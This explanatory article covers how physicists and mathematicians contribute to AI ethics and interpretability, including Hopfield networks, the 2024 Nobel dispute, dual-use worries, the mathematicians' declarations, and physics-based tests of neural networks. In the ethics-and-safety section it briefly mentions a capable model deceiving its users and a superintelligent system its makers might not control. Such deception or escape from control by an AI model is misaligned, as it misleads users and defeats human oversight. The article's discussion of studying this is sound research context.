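# Scientists from outside machine learning in AI ethics and interpretability research

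## Who counts as an outside scientist, and what work are they asked to join?

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn from examples rather than from instructions written by a person. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) comes from it. The researchers who build and study these systems publish mainly at three conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and work for the companies and university departments that send papers there. Most physicists, statisticians, neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers work elsewhere. Some have offered to help judge how AI affects people, or to help explain how the systems work inside. In 2020, the particle physicist Savannah Thais urged her colleagues to take part in AI ethics. The Simons Collaboration, a privately funded group of physicists, neuroscientists and computer scientists, studies how neural networks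 learn and compute.

### Weights, activations and what they leave unexplained

An artificial neural network is a large set of simple, connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, which normally stays fixed after training. A unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by the weight of the connection it arrived on, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. That number is the unit's activation, and it changes with each input to the network.

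Training a neural network means searching for good weights. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* (2024) gives the example of a network that labels a picture of a rabbit as a turtle. The trainer defines an error function, which measures how far the output is from the correct answer, and calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The trainer then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Backpropagation is a method for calculating all these rates of change at once by applying the chain rule of calculus backward from the output.

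Suppose a network has a single weight, which starts at 0.8, and its output is the weight times the input. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 1, the output is 1.6 and the squared error is 0.36. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is 2 × 0.6 × 2 = 2.4. Because the slope is positive, lowering the weight reduces the error. Lowering it by a tenth of the slope brings the weight to 0.56, the output to 1.12 and the squared error to about 0.014. Training a large language model repeats this with vast numbers of examples, and the model can have more than a trillion adjustable numbers, according to Davour (2024), in *They used physics to find patterns in information*.

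Nobody writes down the method a neural network uses to tell rabbits from turtles. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in an interview published by the Nobel Prize organisation (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*) that people write the program that governs how the network learns, but the finished system gets its structure from the data. An engineer can therefore have every weight on a disk and still not know how the network works.

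Neural networks are hard to understand partly because they are large, but smaller ones would be hard to understand too. In *Moving boundaries*, the biophysicist Bialek (2024) observes that it is nearly impossible to say what any one node does, because the work is spread over many nodes acting together. *Eight challenges in developing theory of intelligence* recounts the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the task a neural system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical circuit that carries out the algorithm. A file of weights describes the circuit completely, and the task is usually known, but nobody knows the algorithm. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) compares the problem to the wetness of water, which arises from the interaction of many molecules and is not a property of any single one.

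Interpretability is research that tries to explain how a trained model produces its outputs. Some methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. For example, a researcher might cover parts of a picture that a model labels "rabbit", one at a time, to see whether the label changes. If it changes to "turtle" when the ears are covered, the ears mattered. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the internal parts and steps that carry out the computation. A mechanistic explanation of how a language model correctly completes a name might be that one group of units finds the last place where the first half of the name appeared, and another group copies the word that came next. A researcher can test this explanation by switching off the first group to see whether the copying stops.

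A probe is a simple model that a researcher trains to read some property from a network's activations. To build one for sentiment, the researcher runs a thousand film reviews through a language model, records the activations for each, and fits a formula that uses them to separate favourable reviews from hostile ones. If the formula also works on reviews it was not fitted to, the activations contain information about sentiment. The probe alone cannot show whether the model uses that information.

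### Ethics and safety

AI ethics is the study of harms, fairness, accountability and responsibility in the making and use of AI. AI safety is research on keeping AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. The definitions overlap, but the typical concerns differ. Hinton gives an example of each in his interview. A model that learns from past parole decisions in which white prisoners went free and black prisoners did not will recommend more decisions like them. That system works as it was trained to, and the questions are who is harmed and who is responsible. His other example is a system more intelligent than its makers, which raises the question of whether they or anyone else could control or stop it.

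Many problems belong to both fields. Hinton lists the use of AI to design new viruses among the near-term misuses, and safety researchers study it too. Interpretability can also serve either field, because checking whether a parole model relies on race and checking whether a capable model is deceiving its users both require seeing how the model produced its output.

Hinton says he worries less about discrimination than others do, because one can freeze a model's weights and measure its bias, whereas people behave differently when they know someone is measuring them. This seems half right, since freezing the weights makes the measurement repeatable. But someone still has to decide which differences between groups are unfair, and a computer science degree doesn't specifically prepare people to do that.

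### Training, post and place of publication

An outside scientist is a researcher whose training, post or usual place of publication is in a discipline other than machine learning. Anyone can look up all three, and they may be in different disciplines.

John Hopfield's career shows that a scientist can be an outsider to machine learning by training and by post, yet publish at the field's own conferences. He took his doctorate at Cornell in 1958 and made his name with the physics of crystals. By 1980 his interests had drifted away from those of his fellow physicists at Princeton, and he left, as Davour relates, for a professorship of chemistry and biology at the California Institute of Technology, which formally made him an outsider to physics too. There he did his best-known work on neural networks, which he published in general science journals and in journals of biology. In 2016 and 2021,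 he and Dmitry Krotov published papers on the same kind of network at NeurIPS and ICLR.

A physicist who joins an AI company is another mixed case, an outsider by training but an insider by job and usually, before long, by publication. The "or" in the definition makes it broad enough to include such people, so "outside" can refer to quite different advantages. Training in another field brings its methods. Working elsewhere may bring independence from the companies, though often with less access to their models and computers. Publishing elsewhere puts the work before reviewers with other standards. An argument for involving outsiders that rests on their independence does not apply to a physicist employed by an AI company.

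### Magnets and memories

Scientists from other fields have worked on neural networks from the start. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) begins its history of the subject in 1943 with a neuroscientist, Warren McCulloch, and a logician, Walter Pitts, who described a neuron as a device that adds up weighted signals and either fires or does not. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are repeatedly active together. Early analyses of the perceptron, a network that learned to sort images, appeared in *Reviews of Modern Physics* in 1962. Several researchers had modelled networks on magnets before Hopfield did so in 1982, but his version was the one that drew large numbers of physicists into the subject.

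In a simple model of a magnet, each atom has a spin, s, that points up (+1) or down (−1). Each pair of atoms has a coupling, w, which is positive if the pair has lower energy when its spins agree and negative if it has lower energy when they differ. The energy of the whole arrangement is

E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of atoms i and j. Hopfield took over this formula and changed what the letters stood for. The spins became units that fire or stay silent, and the couplings became the weights between them.

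Hopfield also required the weight from unit i to unit j to equal the weight from j to i, a rule real neurons do not obey. This symmetry guarantees that the network settles into a stable state. Let hᵢ be the weighted sum of the signals reaching unit i. The network picks a unit at random and sets it to +1 if hᵢ is positive and to −1 if hᵢ is negative. Whenever this flips the unit, the energy falls by exactly 2|hᵢ|. Since the energy never rises and the network has only finitely many states, the network must eventually reach a state where no single flip would lower the energy. He pictured this as a ball rolling into the nearest valley.

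He then put the valleys where he wanted them. For every pattern that the network should store, the weight between two units goes up by 1 if the units agree in that pattern and down by 1 if they differ. With four units and the single pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1), each of the six pairs contributes −1 to the energy, for a total of −6. Flipping the first unit changes the contribution of its three pairs to +1, which raises the energy to 0. The signals reaching that unit add up to +3, so it flips back, which restores the stored pattern and returns the energy to −6.

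The same weights can store several patterns, but only up to a limit. Hopfield estimated that limit at roughly 0.15 patterns per unit, or four patterns for the network of 30 units and 435 connections in his 1982 paper. Physicists soon calculated it precisely, using mathematics they had developed for spin glasses, which are magnets whose couplings have mixed signs. Bialek explains that they found a true phase transition, in which recall in a very large network collapses abruptly when the number of patterns per unit reaches a critical value.

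Hopfield's network is also a small, fully understood example of the problem that interpretability researchers face. Once the network holds several patterns, a weight of +1 means only that two units agreed in one more pattern than they differed in, so the weight can't be traced to a particular memory. The energy function explains recall completely, but a person could read all 435 weights without suspecting that the function exists.

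A Hopfield network's energy can only fall, so the network stays in the first valley it reaches, even if a much deeper one lies nearby. Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski dealt with this by adding randomness. Hinton had studied experimental psychology and then artificial intelligence, and Sejnowski was a physicist who had written his doctorate under Hopfield and moved into neuroscience. In their Boltzmann machine, described in Hinton's Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines* (2024), a unit with a strongly positive input almost always switches on, but a unit whose input is near zero is about equally likely to be on or off. The network can therefore climb out of a valley now and then. It never settles into one state, but the share of time it spends in each comes to follow a law from nineteenth-century physics, in which the probability of a state is proportional to e^(−E/T), where E is the state's energy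 and the "temperature" T sets the amount of noise. With the energies of the four-unit example, the stored pattern is about 20 times as likely as the damaged one at T = 2, and less than three times as likely at T = 6.

The other addition was a set of hidden units, which can capture regularities in the data but do not stand for any part of it. Learning alternates between two phases. In the first, the trainer fixes the visible units to match a real example, lets the hidden units settle, and slightly strengthens the connection between any two units that are on together. In the second, the network runs freely, and the trainer slightly weakens the connections between units that are on together. Over many rounds, the patterns the network generates by itself come to resemble the real examples.

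The procedure was elegant but far too slow. A simpler version, with no connections among the hidden units, was fast enough to use. From 2006, researchers stacked these simpler machines to give deep networks a good starting point before training them by backpropagation. They soon found other ways to do that and stopped using Boltzmann machines, which Hinton calls "historical enzymes" because they helped deep learning develop but are not part of the result.

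### The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics

On 8 October 2024 the Academy awarded the Nobel physics prize to Hopfield and Hinton for discoveries and inventions "that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". Objections came within minutes. *AI Comes to the Nobels*, in Scientific American, quotes the astrophysicist Jonathan Pritchard, who found it "hard to see that this is a physics discovery" and suspected that AI hype had influenced the committee. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said the work was computer science. Matt Strassler, a theoretical physicist, replied in effect that the question was badly posed, since the research drew on physics, mathematics, computer science and neuroscience and belonged to all of them. Hinton's own first thought on hearing the news was that he does not do physics. He told Metz (2024), in *The Godfather of AI*, that a Nobel Prize for computer science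 would suit the work better, if there were one.

The Academy has the stronger argument about the history. Hopfield's network uses the energy function of a magnet, and the Boltzmann machine takes its probabilities from statistical physics. The link to present-day AI is weaker. Hinton told Metz that backpropagation, the technique behind current models, has less to do with physics. Bialek, who greatly admires Hopfield, grants that ChatGPT might have come about without either network.

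The rest of the disagreement is about what makes something physics. If physics is defined by its subject matter, a program that recognises rabbits does not qualify. Hopfield has always defined it by its approach, as the conviction that one can take a thing apart, experiment on it and arrive at a quantitative understanding of how it behaves. Bialek adds that the field's borders have moved before, and that many physicists once looked down on the study of solids, which is now a core part of physics. This view is reasonable, but by Hopfield's standard many people in machine learning are already physicists, which makes it hard to say who is outside. Degrees, posts and journals are cruder criteria, but they do separate outsiders from people in the field.

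A prize for work done in the 1980s also cannot show that physicists, statisticians or philosophers have something to add to AI ethics and interpretability now. That depends on why they should take part, what stops those who would like to, and how those who have taken part went about it.

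## Why do scientists say they should take part in AI ethics?

Savannah Thais was a doctoral student in particle physics when she went to the 2017 NeurIPS conference to learn techniques for identifying electrons. According to Symmetry's *A physicists’ guide to the ethics of artificial intelligence*, a talk there by the AI researcher Kate Crawford about bias in machine-learning algorithms changed her outlook. Thais has since made several arguments for bringing physicists into AI ethics. Other scientists have added their own, and some of these arguments are much better than others.

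### A duty to take part

In July 2020, Thais argued in *Physicists Must Engage with AI Ethics, Now* that physicists had a duty to join the debate. Governments and other organisations were already using poorly tested algorithms to help decide who got bail, a job or health care, and the rare audits often found the predictions biased or wrong. Physicists also used AI heavily. About half the pre-meeting courses and tutorials planned for that year's American Physical Society March Meeting were about AI, and many graduate students and postdocs were leaving physics for jobs in the field. In her view, physicists were responsible for the effects of their algorithms even if they had written them to do physics.

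One reason Thais gives physicists for taking part in AI ethics is that they belong to communities AI affects. So do people in other professions, so this gives physicists no special reason to act. Another is that physicists help make AI, which is more specific but applies to fewer people. For example, a physicist who uses a standard program to sort particle collisions has contributed nothing to the software used in bail decisions.

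Thais has a better argument, based on the students who leave physics. She told Julianna Photopoulos, for a 2021 Physics World article on bias in AI, that many of the companies hiring physicists use data about people, so "we have to prepare our students to do that work responsibly". Chemistry departments teach laboratory safety to students who will work in industry, and a physics department that teaches neural networks can reasonably do something similar. But this argument supports only a duty to teach. It doesn't show that the teachers have anything to add to research on AI ethics.

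Most of Thais's requests in the essay are modest. She wants physicists to read the scholars who already work on the subject, find out how AI is used in their own towns, question colleagues whose research looks harmful, and speak to policymakers. The only request that depends much on what physicists know is that they offer their technical skills to people resisting surveillance or prejudiced uses of AI.

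### Galaxies and faces

Brian Nord, a cosmologist at Fermilab and the University of Chicago, looks for gravitational lenses, places in the sky where the gravity of a nearer object bends the light of a galaxy behind it, making the galaxy look stretched or magnified. He and his colleagues used to search thousands of candidate images for them by eye. Around 2015 he tired of this, looked for an algorithm that could help, and came across face recognition. It worked on galaxies too, because a neural network processes images of both faces and galaxies as grids of numbers.

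A year later Nord read an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that software American courts used to predict who would reoffend was biased against Black people. Nord, who is Black, told Gizmodo that he had spent years getting excited about neural networks while applications that could harm him were already in use. He began to worry about dual use, the possibility that a technique developed for a harmless purpose can also serve a harmful one. If he found a way to recognise a lens from 50 labelled pictures instead of 5,000, someone with 50 photographs of a protester could try the same method.

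In Nord's own case, however, the technique was applied to faces first and galaxies later. Jessica Esquivel, a physicist at Fermilab, told Photopoulos that many of the algorithms used on particle-physics data are adapted from designs that AI experts built and trained on standard industry data. Someone who adapts a finished method usually adds little to it, and the companies that sell face recognition don't need an astronomer's help. The worry applies more strongly to physicists who invent general methods, but they are also the least able to foresee the uses. Hopfield could hardly have predicted in 1982 what people would do with neural networks.

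Dual use is mainly a reason for scientists to be careful with their own work, and Nord, a cosmologist, treats it that way. He told Gizmodo that he has to keep asking whether he should do AI work at all. He said institutions have safety checklists for people who want to take out a ladder, and wondered why AI has nothing similar. He would like public agencies to ask such questions before anyone uses an algorithm on people. He does not claim to be good at judging bail software, and his position does not require it.

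### The example of the bomb

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares AI with nuclear weapons. He said in 2020 that he felt responsible for his profession's part in building them, and that the United States and Russia had since come close to accidental war more than a dozen times. He believes this history gives physicists a special role in AI ethics.

Joseph Rotblat's career shows what such a role can involve. He worked on the American atomic bomb and left the project in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up trying to build one. Ten years later, an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout. Rotblat used measurements from the boat to work out how the bomb had been built and to show that it released far more radioactivity than officials had admitted. He also helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists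 from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and the conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

Rotblat could do this because he knew nuclear physics. Most people with comparable knowledge of today's AI work in machine learning, many of them at AI companies. A cosmologist who worries about AI is more like a chemist who worried about the bomb, numerate but without the relevant expertise. Tegmark was born 22 years after Hiroshima, so it is hard to see how he could have inherited responsibility for it, let alone a qualification to judge a different technology.

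The comparison works better as a warning about what happens to science during an arms race. Physicists do have experience of talking to colleagues in rival countries, and the Pugwash conferences are a useful precedent. But an AI version would need people who know how the leading systems work, and most physicists would have to learn that first.

### Data with known faults

Thais's later arguments are easier to test because they concern what physicists know. In slides for a 2024 talk, *AI Ethics for Science + Science for AI Ethics*, Thais proposes physics as a "sandbox", a place to try out methods safely before using them on people. Physicists often know how their instruments distort the data, and in a simulation they also know the correct answer, so they can check whether a method for removing bias works.

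A detector might record 90% of type A particles but only 60% of type B. If physicists simulate 1,000 of each, the detector records 900 As and 600 Bs, so type A makes up 60% of the data but only half of the particles. Because the physicists know the true share is 50%, they can check whether a method for removing bias restores it.

Police records might list 900 offences in one neighbourhood and 600 in another. The difference may arise because the police patrol the first more heavily, because people there commit more offences, or both. Nobody has a list of the offences the police missed, so nobody can check a corrected figure against the true total. Even with a complete list, people would still have to decide which offences a model should predict.

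Data about people can also change in response to the model, whereas classifying a galaxy does not change it. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, notes that using a model can alter the data to which it is then applied. If police send more patrols to the first neighbourhood because of a model's prediction, they will record more offences there, and next year's data will seem to confirm the prediction.

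In physics, Thais can often describe the whole range of conditions in which a model has to work, but she concedes that this may be impossible in other fields. When she tried to do it for a model that extracts recommendations from policy documents, she used properties such as topic, sentence length and the use of words like "should" and "must".

Researchers can still use a sandbox to expose a weak method or an exaggerated claim. One of Thais's examples is equivariant networks, whose design guarantees that their output responds correctly to rotations of the input or similar changes. They appeal to physicists because the laws of physics do not depend on which way the apparatus faces. Thais compared networks that identify whether a top quark produced a spray of particles. The most accurate, at 94.3%, was equivariant, but another equivariant network reached only 92.9%, slightly less than a simple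 linear formula with about 1,000 adjustable numbers.

Building a symmetry into a network does not always help, and the clearest benefit came when data were scarce. With 0.5% of the training data, one equivariant network kept 99% of its full accuracy, while an ordinary network kept 97%. Nord has also tested neural networks on a well-understood system, a simulated pendulum. But none of the worked examples in Thais's slides tests a method for removing bias, which is the use that matters most to ethics. For now, physics data could help researchers reject bad methods, but success on particle data would not show that a method is safe to use on people.

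### The empirical gap

Thais's broadest criticism is that machine learning researchers do too little hypothesis-driven testing. She calls this the "empirical gap", a phrase from the title of her 2024 article in Nature Reviews Physics. Some researchers prove theorems about what learning algorithms can do, but she argues in her slides that much of the recent work on large models is closer to observation, such as noticing and reporting that a model appears to reason about other people's thoughts.

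She recommends following the ordinary procedure of an experiment. A physicist who wants to identify Higgs bosons might suspect that the angle between the particles they decay into is informative. The physicist chooses the data and the model in advance, runs the test, and checks whether the result beats existing methods by more than the uncertainty. Choosing in advance matters because someone who tries 20 models and reports the best one may have found only one that did well by chance.

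Epstein (2018), in *Closing the AI Knowledge Gap*, made a similar case six years earlier. AI researchers usually test hypotheses in order to build something better, and new systems appear faster than studies of how they behave. Epstein proposed including more researchers who are good at forming and testing hypotheses about behaviour, and setting up a market in which some people would submit algorithms and others would devise tests for them.

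As an example of what goes wrong, Thais cites a study by Fabio Motoki and colleagues that found a strong liberal bias in ChatGPT. They compared the chatbot's responses to political statements when it answered as itself and when it impersonated people from one side of politics. They repeated every question 100 times to reduce random variation, but repetition could not remove errors that were present every time. They used multiple-choice questions and prompts that pushed the model to give an opinion, so the results might not reflect the answers an ordinary user would get. They also asked all the questions in one session, and the results depended on the order.

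The example is good, but it does not support the case for outside scientists, because outsiders made the mistakes and researchers much closer to machine learning caught them. Motoki works in a business school, and the study appeared in Public Choice, a journal of economics and political science. The critics Thais cites, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, are computer scientists.

Particle physicists are unusually strict about evidence. CERN Courier's *Designing an AI physicist* claims that they are well placed to develop trustworthy AI because their field requires five-sigma evidence for a discovery. If there were nothing to discover, chance would produce so strong a signal only about once in 3.5 million tries. Five sigma doesn't protect against a faulty measurement, though. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos travelling faster than light with a significance of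 about six sigma, but the main cause was a loose cable, which they found themselves. The habit of looking for such faults is probably more useful to AI research than the five-sigma threshold.

In the abstract of the 2026 talk *Designing Responsible AI*, Thais describes physicists as "uniquely positioned" to help, citing their skill in designing experiments and estimating uncertainty. "Well positioned" would be easier to defend, because statisticians also specialize in uncertainty, and psychologists have long designed experiments on subjects whose answers depend on how questions are asked.

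### Measurement and moral judgement

Vivek Nallur, who works on AI ethics at University College Dublin, has a more basic objection, which is that people in an ethical conflict often want different things and more mathematics will not settle the conflict. In the Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Participants from more collectivist cultures, such as China and Japan, showed a weaker preference for saving the young over the old. Nallur asks whose ethics a car should follow if it is programmed in Germany and driven in Asia.

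But many of the harms that worry Thais and Nord involve no such conflict. Photopoulos describes how the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial face-analysis systems on 1,270 photographs of politicians. The systems misidentified darker-skinned women nearly 35% of the time and were almost always right about white men. Few people would defend that result, and the hard part was discovering it. Deborah Raji, another computer scientist, led a repeat of the test a year later and found that the three companies' systems had improved significantly. Nallur's objection does not rule out this sort of work, although these tests did not require physicists.

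Measurement can solve only part of the problem. Making face recognition equally accurate for everyone does not settle whether the police should use it, and it might make surveillance more effective. Researchers also disagree about which numerical definition of fairness to use, if any. Training in physics gives no special authority on these questions, and physicists may be badly placed to notice some harms. Women receive about 20% of physics degrees in the United States, and Black students received barely 3% of undergraduate physics degrees in 2017. Thais herself told Photopoulos that many physicists have no direct experience of the communities these algorithms affect.

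Nord answers that physicists should not try to do this alone. "We can't do it ourselves as physicists", he told Gizmodo, because they have no background in social science or the study of technology. He wants them to work with ethicists and social scientists, and complains that physical and computer scientists don't read enough work from those fields. Nallur also thinks it better to have more kinds of people in the discussion. His objection defeats the idea that physicists can solve ethical problems by themselves, but Nord does not hold that idea.

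### What physicists discussed in Santa Barbara

On 11 December 2025, more than 20 physicists who use AI in their research met at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara to discuss its effect on their field. Thais, who led the session, had given a talk at the institute two days earlier titled *Good AI for Physics Needs AI Ethics* (Thais, 2025). *AI and the Research–Education Environment of Physics* (Thais, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the discussion and gives some idea of which ethical questions physicists raise among themselves.

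In discussing what physics values, the participants stressed testable predictions and curiosity, and objected to the idea that AI would soon "solve" physics. They thought students should sometimes do by hand what a machine could do faster, because a PhD exists partly to educate the student. On AI governance, they worried that competition between countries could lead to another tragedy like the Manhattan Project. They also feared that researchers without access to the best models would fall behind, and that machine-written papers would overwhelm peer review.

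Thais's 2020 essay was about bail, hiring, health care, face recognition and the surveillance of minorities. None of these topics appears in the summary, nor does racial or gender bias. The only large overlap is the idea that physicists can help explain how AI works, because the participants saw AI as another complex system of the kind they train to study.

This is weak evidence about physicists' priorities, because the meeting was about research and education and the questions on the discussion board steered the conversation. But the governance question was broad enough to include policing or employment, and the recorded answers were about science and the rivalry between states. The people who gave those answers also use AI for physics every day and can speak from experience about its effects on physics.

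### Mathematicians defend their field

Mathematicians have explicitly cited protecting their own discipline as a reason to take part. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* of 2 June 2026 grew out of a conference of about 60 people, including philosophers, historians and social scientists as well as mathematicians. Its working group, Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026), warns that AI can produce convincing but false proofs, use people's ideas without credit, and let companies decide which problems get attention. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, says he helped write the declaration to preserve the field's autonomy.

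Mathematicians are asked to disclose the tools they use, take full responsibility for the results, and credit only humans as authors. Professional societies are asked to oppose the use of mathematicians' work as training data without consent, and to support public laboratories independent of industry. Governments are asked to regulate AI companies and pay for public computing. Companies that work with mathematicians are asked to follow the same standards and let employees speak openly about company policy.

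The complaint about secrecy has some basis. Jim Portegies, who convened the group, told Scientific American that companies often keep key details private. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof model had solved three hard competition problems, but the methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

The second declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, appeared on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. In it, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, including Tao (2026), object to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. Solving such a problem used to show that someone had found new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually taught to students.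 The medallists fear that a rush of machine-made answers will cut this process short. They ask mathematicians, companies and society to address the matter urgently, but propose no specific rules.

Terence Tao's signature drew attention because he had been optimistic about AI. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, reports that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months before signing. Another signatory, Stanislav Smirnov, told the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊 (*数学在被毁灭？*, 2026) that friends had compared complaining mathematicians to labourers who resent the mechanical digger. He replied that the right comparison was with an archaeological site, where a digger is faster but may destroy what slower workers would have preserved.

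More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September, but some mathematicians criticised it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, finds it unsurprising that corporations and mathematicians have different goals. He adds that universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish, and that it is strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing results. In the other response, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that ideas of mathematical understanding have changed before and that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood. Nguyen's employer has an interest in the outcome, as do the medallists, whose prestige comes partly from solving hard problems.

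Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, makes the most awkward objection, because he is a Fields medallist and agrees with much of the declaration. It treats problem-solving as a means to understanding, but Gowers says that many mathematicians, himself included, value understanding largely because it helps them solve problems. He does not want to tell them their temperament is wrong.

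Mathematicians are better placed to judge what AI is doing to mathematics than physicists are to judge what it does to defendants or job applicants. They know from experience how a proof becomes something students can learn. That knowledge has limits, as Gowers's dissent shows, and it is relevant to only some of the demands in the declarations. When the Leiden group calls for regulation of military AI and mass surveillance, its members have the same standing as the physicists Thais addressed in 2020. They are citizens with some technical knowledge, and they need help from people who have studied war and policing.

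## What can physics add to the understanding of neural networks?

Explaining how a complicated system behaves is much closer to physicists' usual work than deciding who should get bail. Their clearest results so far come from networks small enough to study completely. Much of the disagreement about the value of physics is about whether those results carry over to the large models people use, which is harder to determine.

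### A pendulum with a known answer

Physicists report a measurement together with an estimate of how far it may be wrong. Neural networks can produce such estimates too, but in most applications nobody knows what the right estimate would be, so it is hard to tell whether the network's is any good. Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, chose a problem where they could calculate it. Brian Nord is the cosmologist who came to worry about face recognition, and João Caldeira was his colleague at Fermilab. They had networks work out the strength of gravity from measurements of a simulated pendulum, an exercise familiar from undergraduate laboratories. The formula is

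g = 4π²L/T²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, L is the length of the pendulum and T is its period, the time it takes to swing over and back.

Suppose L is 1.00 m and T is 2.00 s, each accurate to 1%. The formula gives 39.48 × 1.00 / 4.00, or 9.87 m/s². A length that is 1% too large makes g 1% too large, while a period that is 1% too long makes T² about 2% too large and g about 2% too small. The errors are independent and will sometimes partly cancel, so the standard rule is to add their squares and take the square root, which gives √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2%. The physicist therefore reports 9.87 ± 0.22 m/s².

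Caldeira and Nord trained their networks on 90,000 simulated pendulums. For each pendulum, the networks received 13 numbers: the mass, the length, the widest angle of the swing and ten timings of the period. Every length contained a random error of about 2%. The timings were more accurate for some pendulums than for others.

They compared three common ways for a network to estimate its own error. A deep ensemble trains the same network several times from different random starting weights, and the disagreement between the copies gives part of the estimate. Concrete dropout switches off a random selection of units on each run and measures how much the answer changes. A Bayesian neural network has a range of possible values for each weight instead of one, and samples repeatedly from these ranges. With all three methods, the network also learned to estimate the noise in the measurements.

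When the timing errors ranged from 1% to 5%, all three methods failed. The networks had learned a typical percentage error and gave nearly the same one for every pendulum, however good its timings were. The correlation between their estimates and the correct errors was 0.08 at best, where 1 would be perfect. Averaging ten timings removes much of the timing error, so by the rule above the correct error in g ranged only from about 2.1% to 3.7%. With timing errors of up to 10%, deep ensembles and concrete dropout followed the correct errors fairly well, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.74, but the Bayesian network did not. It reached a similar correlation, 0.72, only when the timing errors went as high as 20%.

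The usual check on such estimates, which counts how often the true answer falls within the network's range, could easily have missed this failure. A network that always gives the average error can pass because it overestimates the error for the good pendulums and underestimates it for the bad ones, and these mistakes cancel out in the count. Caldeira and Nord saw the problem because they knew the correct error for each pendulum.

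The networks did worse on pendulums unlike those in training, where g had always been between 5 and 15 m/s². When the true value was higher, the predictions stayed near 15 and the estimated errors were much too small. Such a network would probably estimate Jupiter's gravity, about 25 m/s², at around 15, with a small estimated error. Concrete dropout was the most overconfident method on unfamiliar inputs, and Caldeira and Nord recommended deep ensembles.

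Computer scientists had already reached the same recommendation by other routes, and they had invented all three methods. The networks were also tiny by present standards, with three layers of 100 units. The two physicists' contribution was a good test. A similar test would be difficult to build for a language model that answers medical questions, because nobody has a formula for how uncertain a medical answer should be.

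### Beliefs in a triangle

The pendulum study examined only the networks' outputs. A more ambitious use of physics is to calculate what a network's internal structure should be and then check whether the network has it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*.

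Their theory, computational mechanics, grew out of research on the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. Two team members, Paul Riechers and Sarah Marzen, had published on it in physics journals, while Adam Shai came from neuroscience. Shai was also affiliated with PIBBSS, an organisation whose fellowship brings researchers from other fields into AI safety.

The theory is easiest to follow with a hidden Markov model, a system that is always in one of several states that an observer cannot see. At each step it may change state, and it emits a symbol that gives a clue to its current state. Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step the system has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others. It then emits a symbol, which in state 1 is A 85% of the time, and B or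 C 7.5% of the time each. In state 2 the most likely symbol is B, and in state 3 it is C, with the same probabilities.

An observer who knows these rules can keep track of the probability of each state. Together, these probabilities are the observer's belief state. Suppose the observer starts with no information, so the belief state is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and then sees an A. Using Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each probability by the chance of seeing an A in that state, which is 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The new belief state is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

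Before using the next symbol, the observer must allow for the chance that the system has changed state. State 1 now has a probability of 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15, or about 0.77, and the other two have about 0.11 each. If the next symbol is B, the observer multiplies these probabilities by 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075 and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives roughly (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). State 2 is now the most probable, but state 1 is still more probable than state 3 because of the earlier A.

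Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner means certainty about one state and the centre means complete ignorance. In the example, the A moves the point most of the way to the first corner, and the B moves it towards the second. Plotting the point for every possible sequence of symbols produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller and smaller copies of itself. Shai and colleagues predicted that this fractal would appear in the activations of a transformer trained only to guess the next symbol.

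To look for it, they recorded the network's 64 activations in the final layer of its residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They also calculated the correct belief for every sequence. They then used linear regression to find the best formula of the form

b ≈ Wa + c

where a is the list of activations, b is the belief, W is a table of fitted weights and c is a list of fitted constants. When they plotted the beliefs that this formula gave, the fractal appeared.

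A regression on 64 numbers sometimes finds a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers ran several checks. A formula fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each sequence had the wrong one, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also took shape gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

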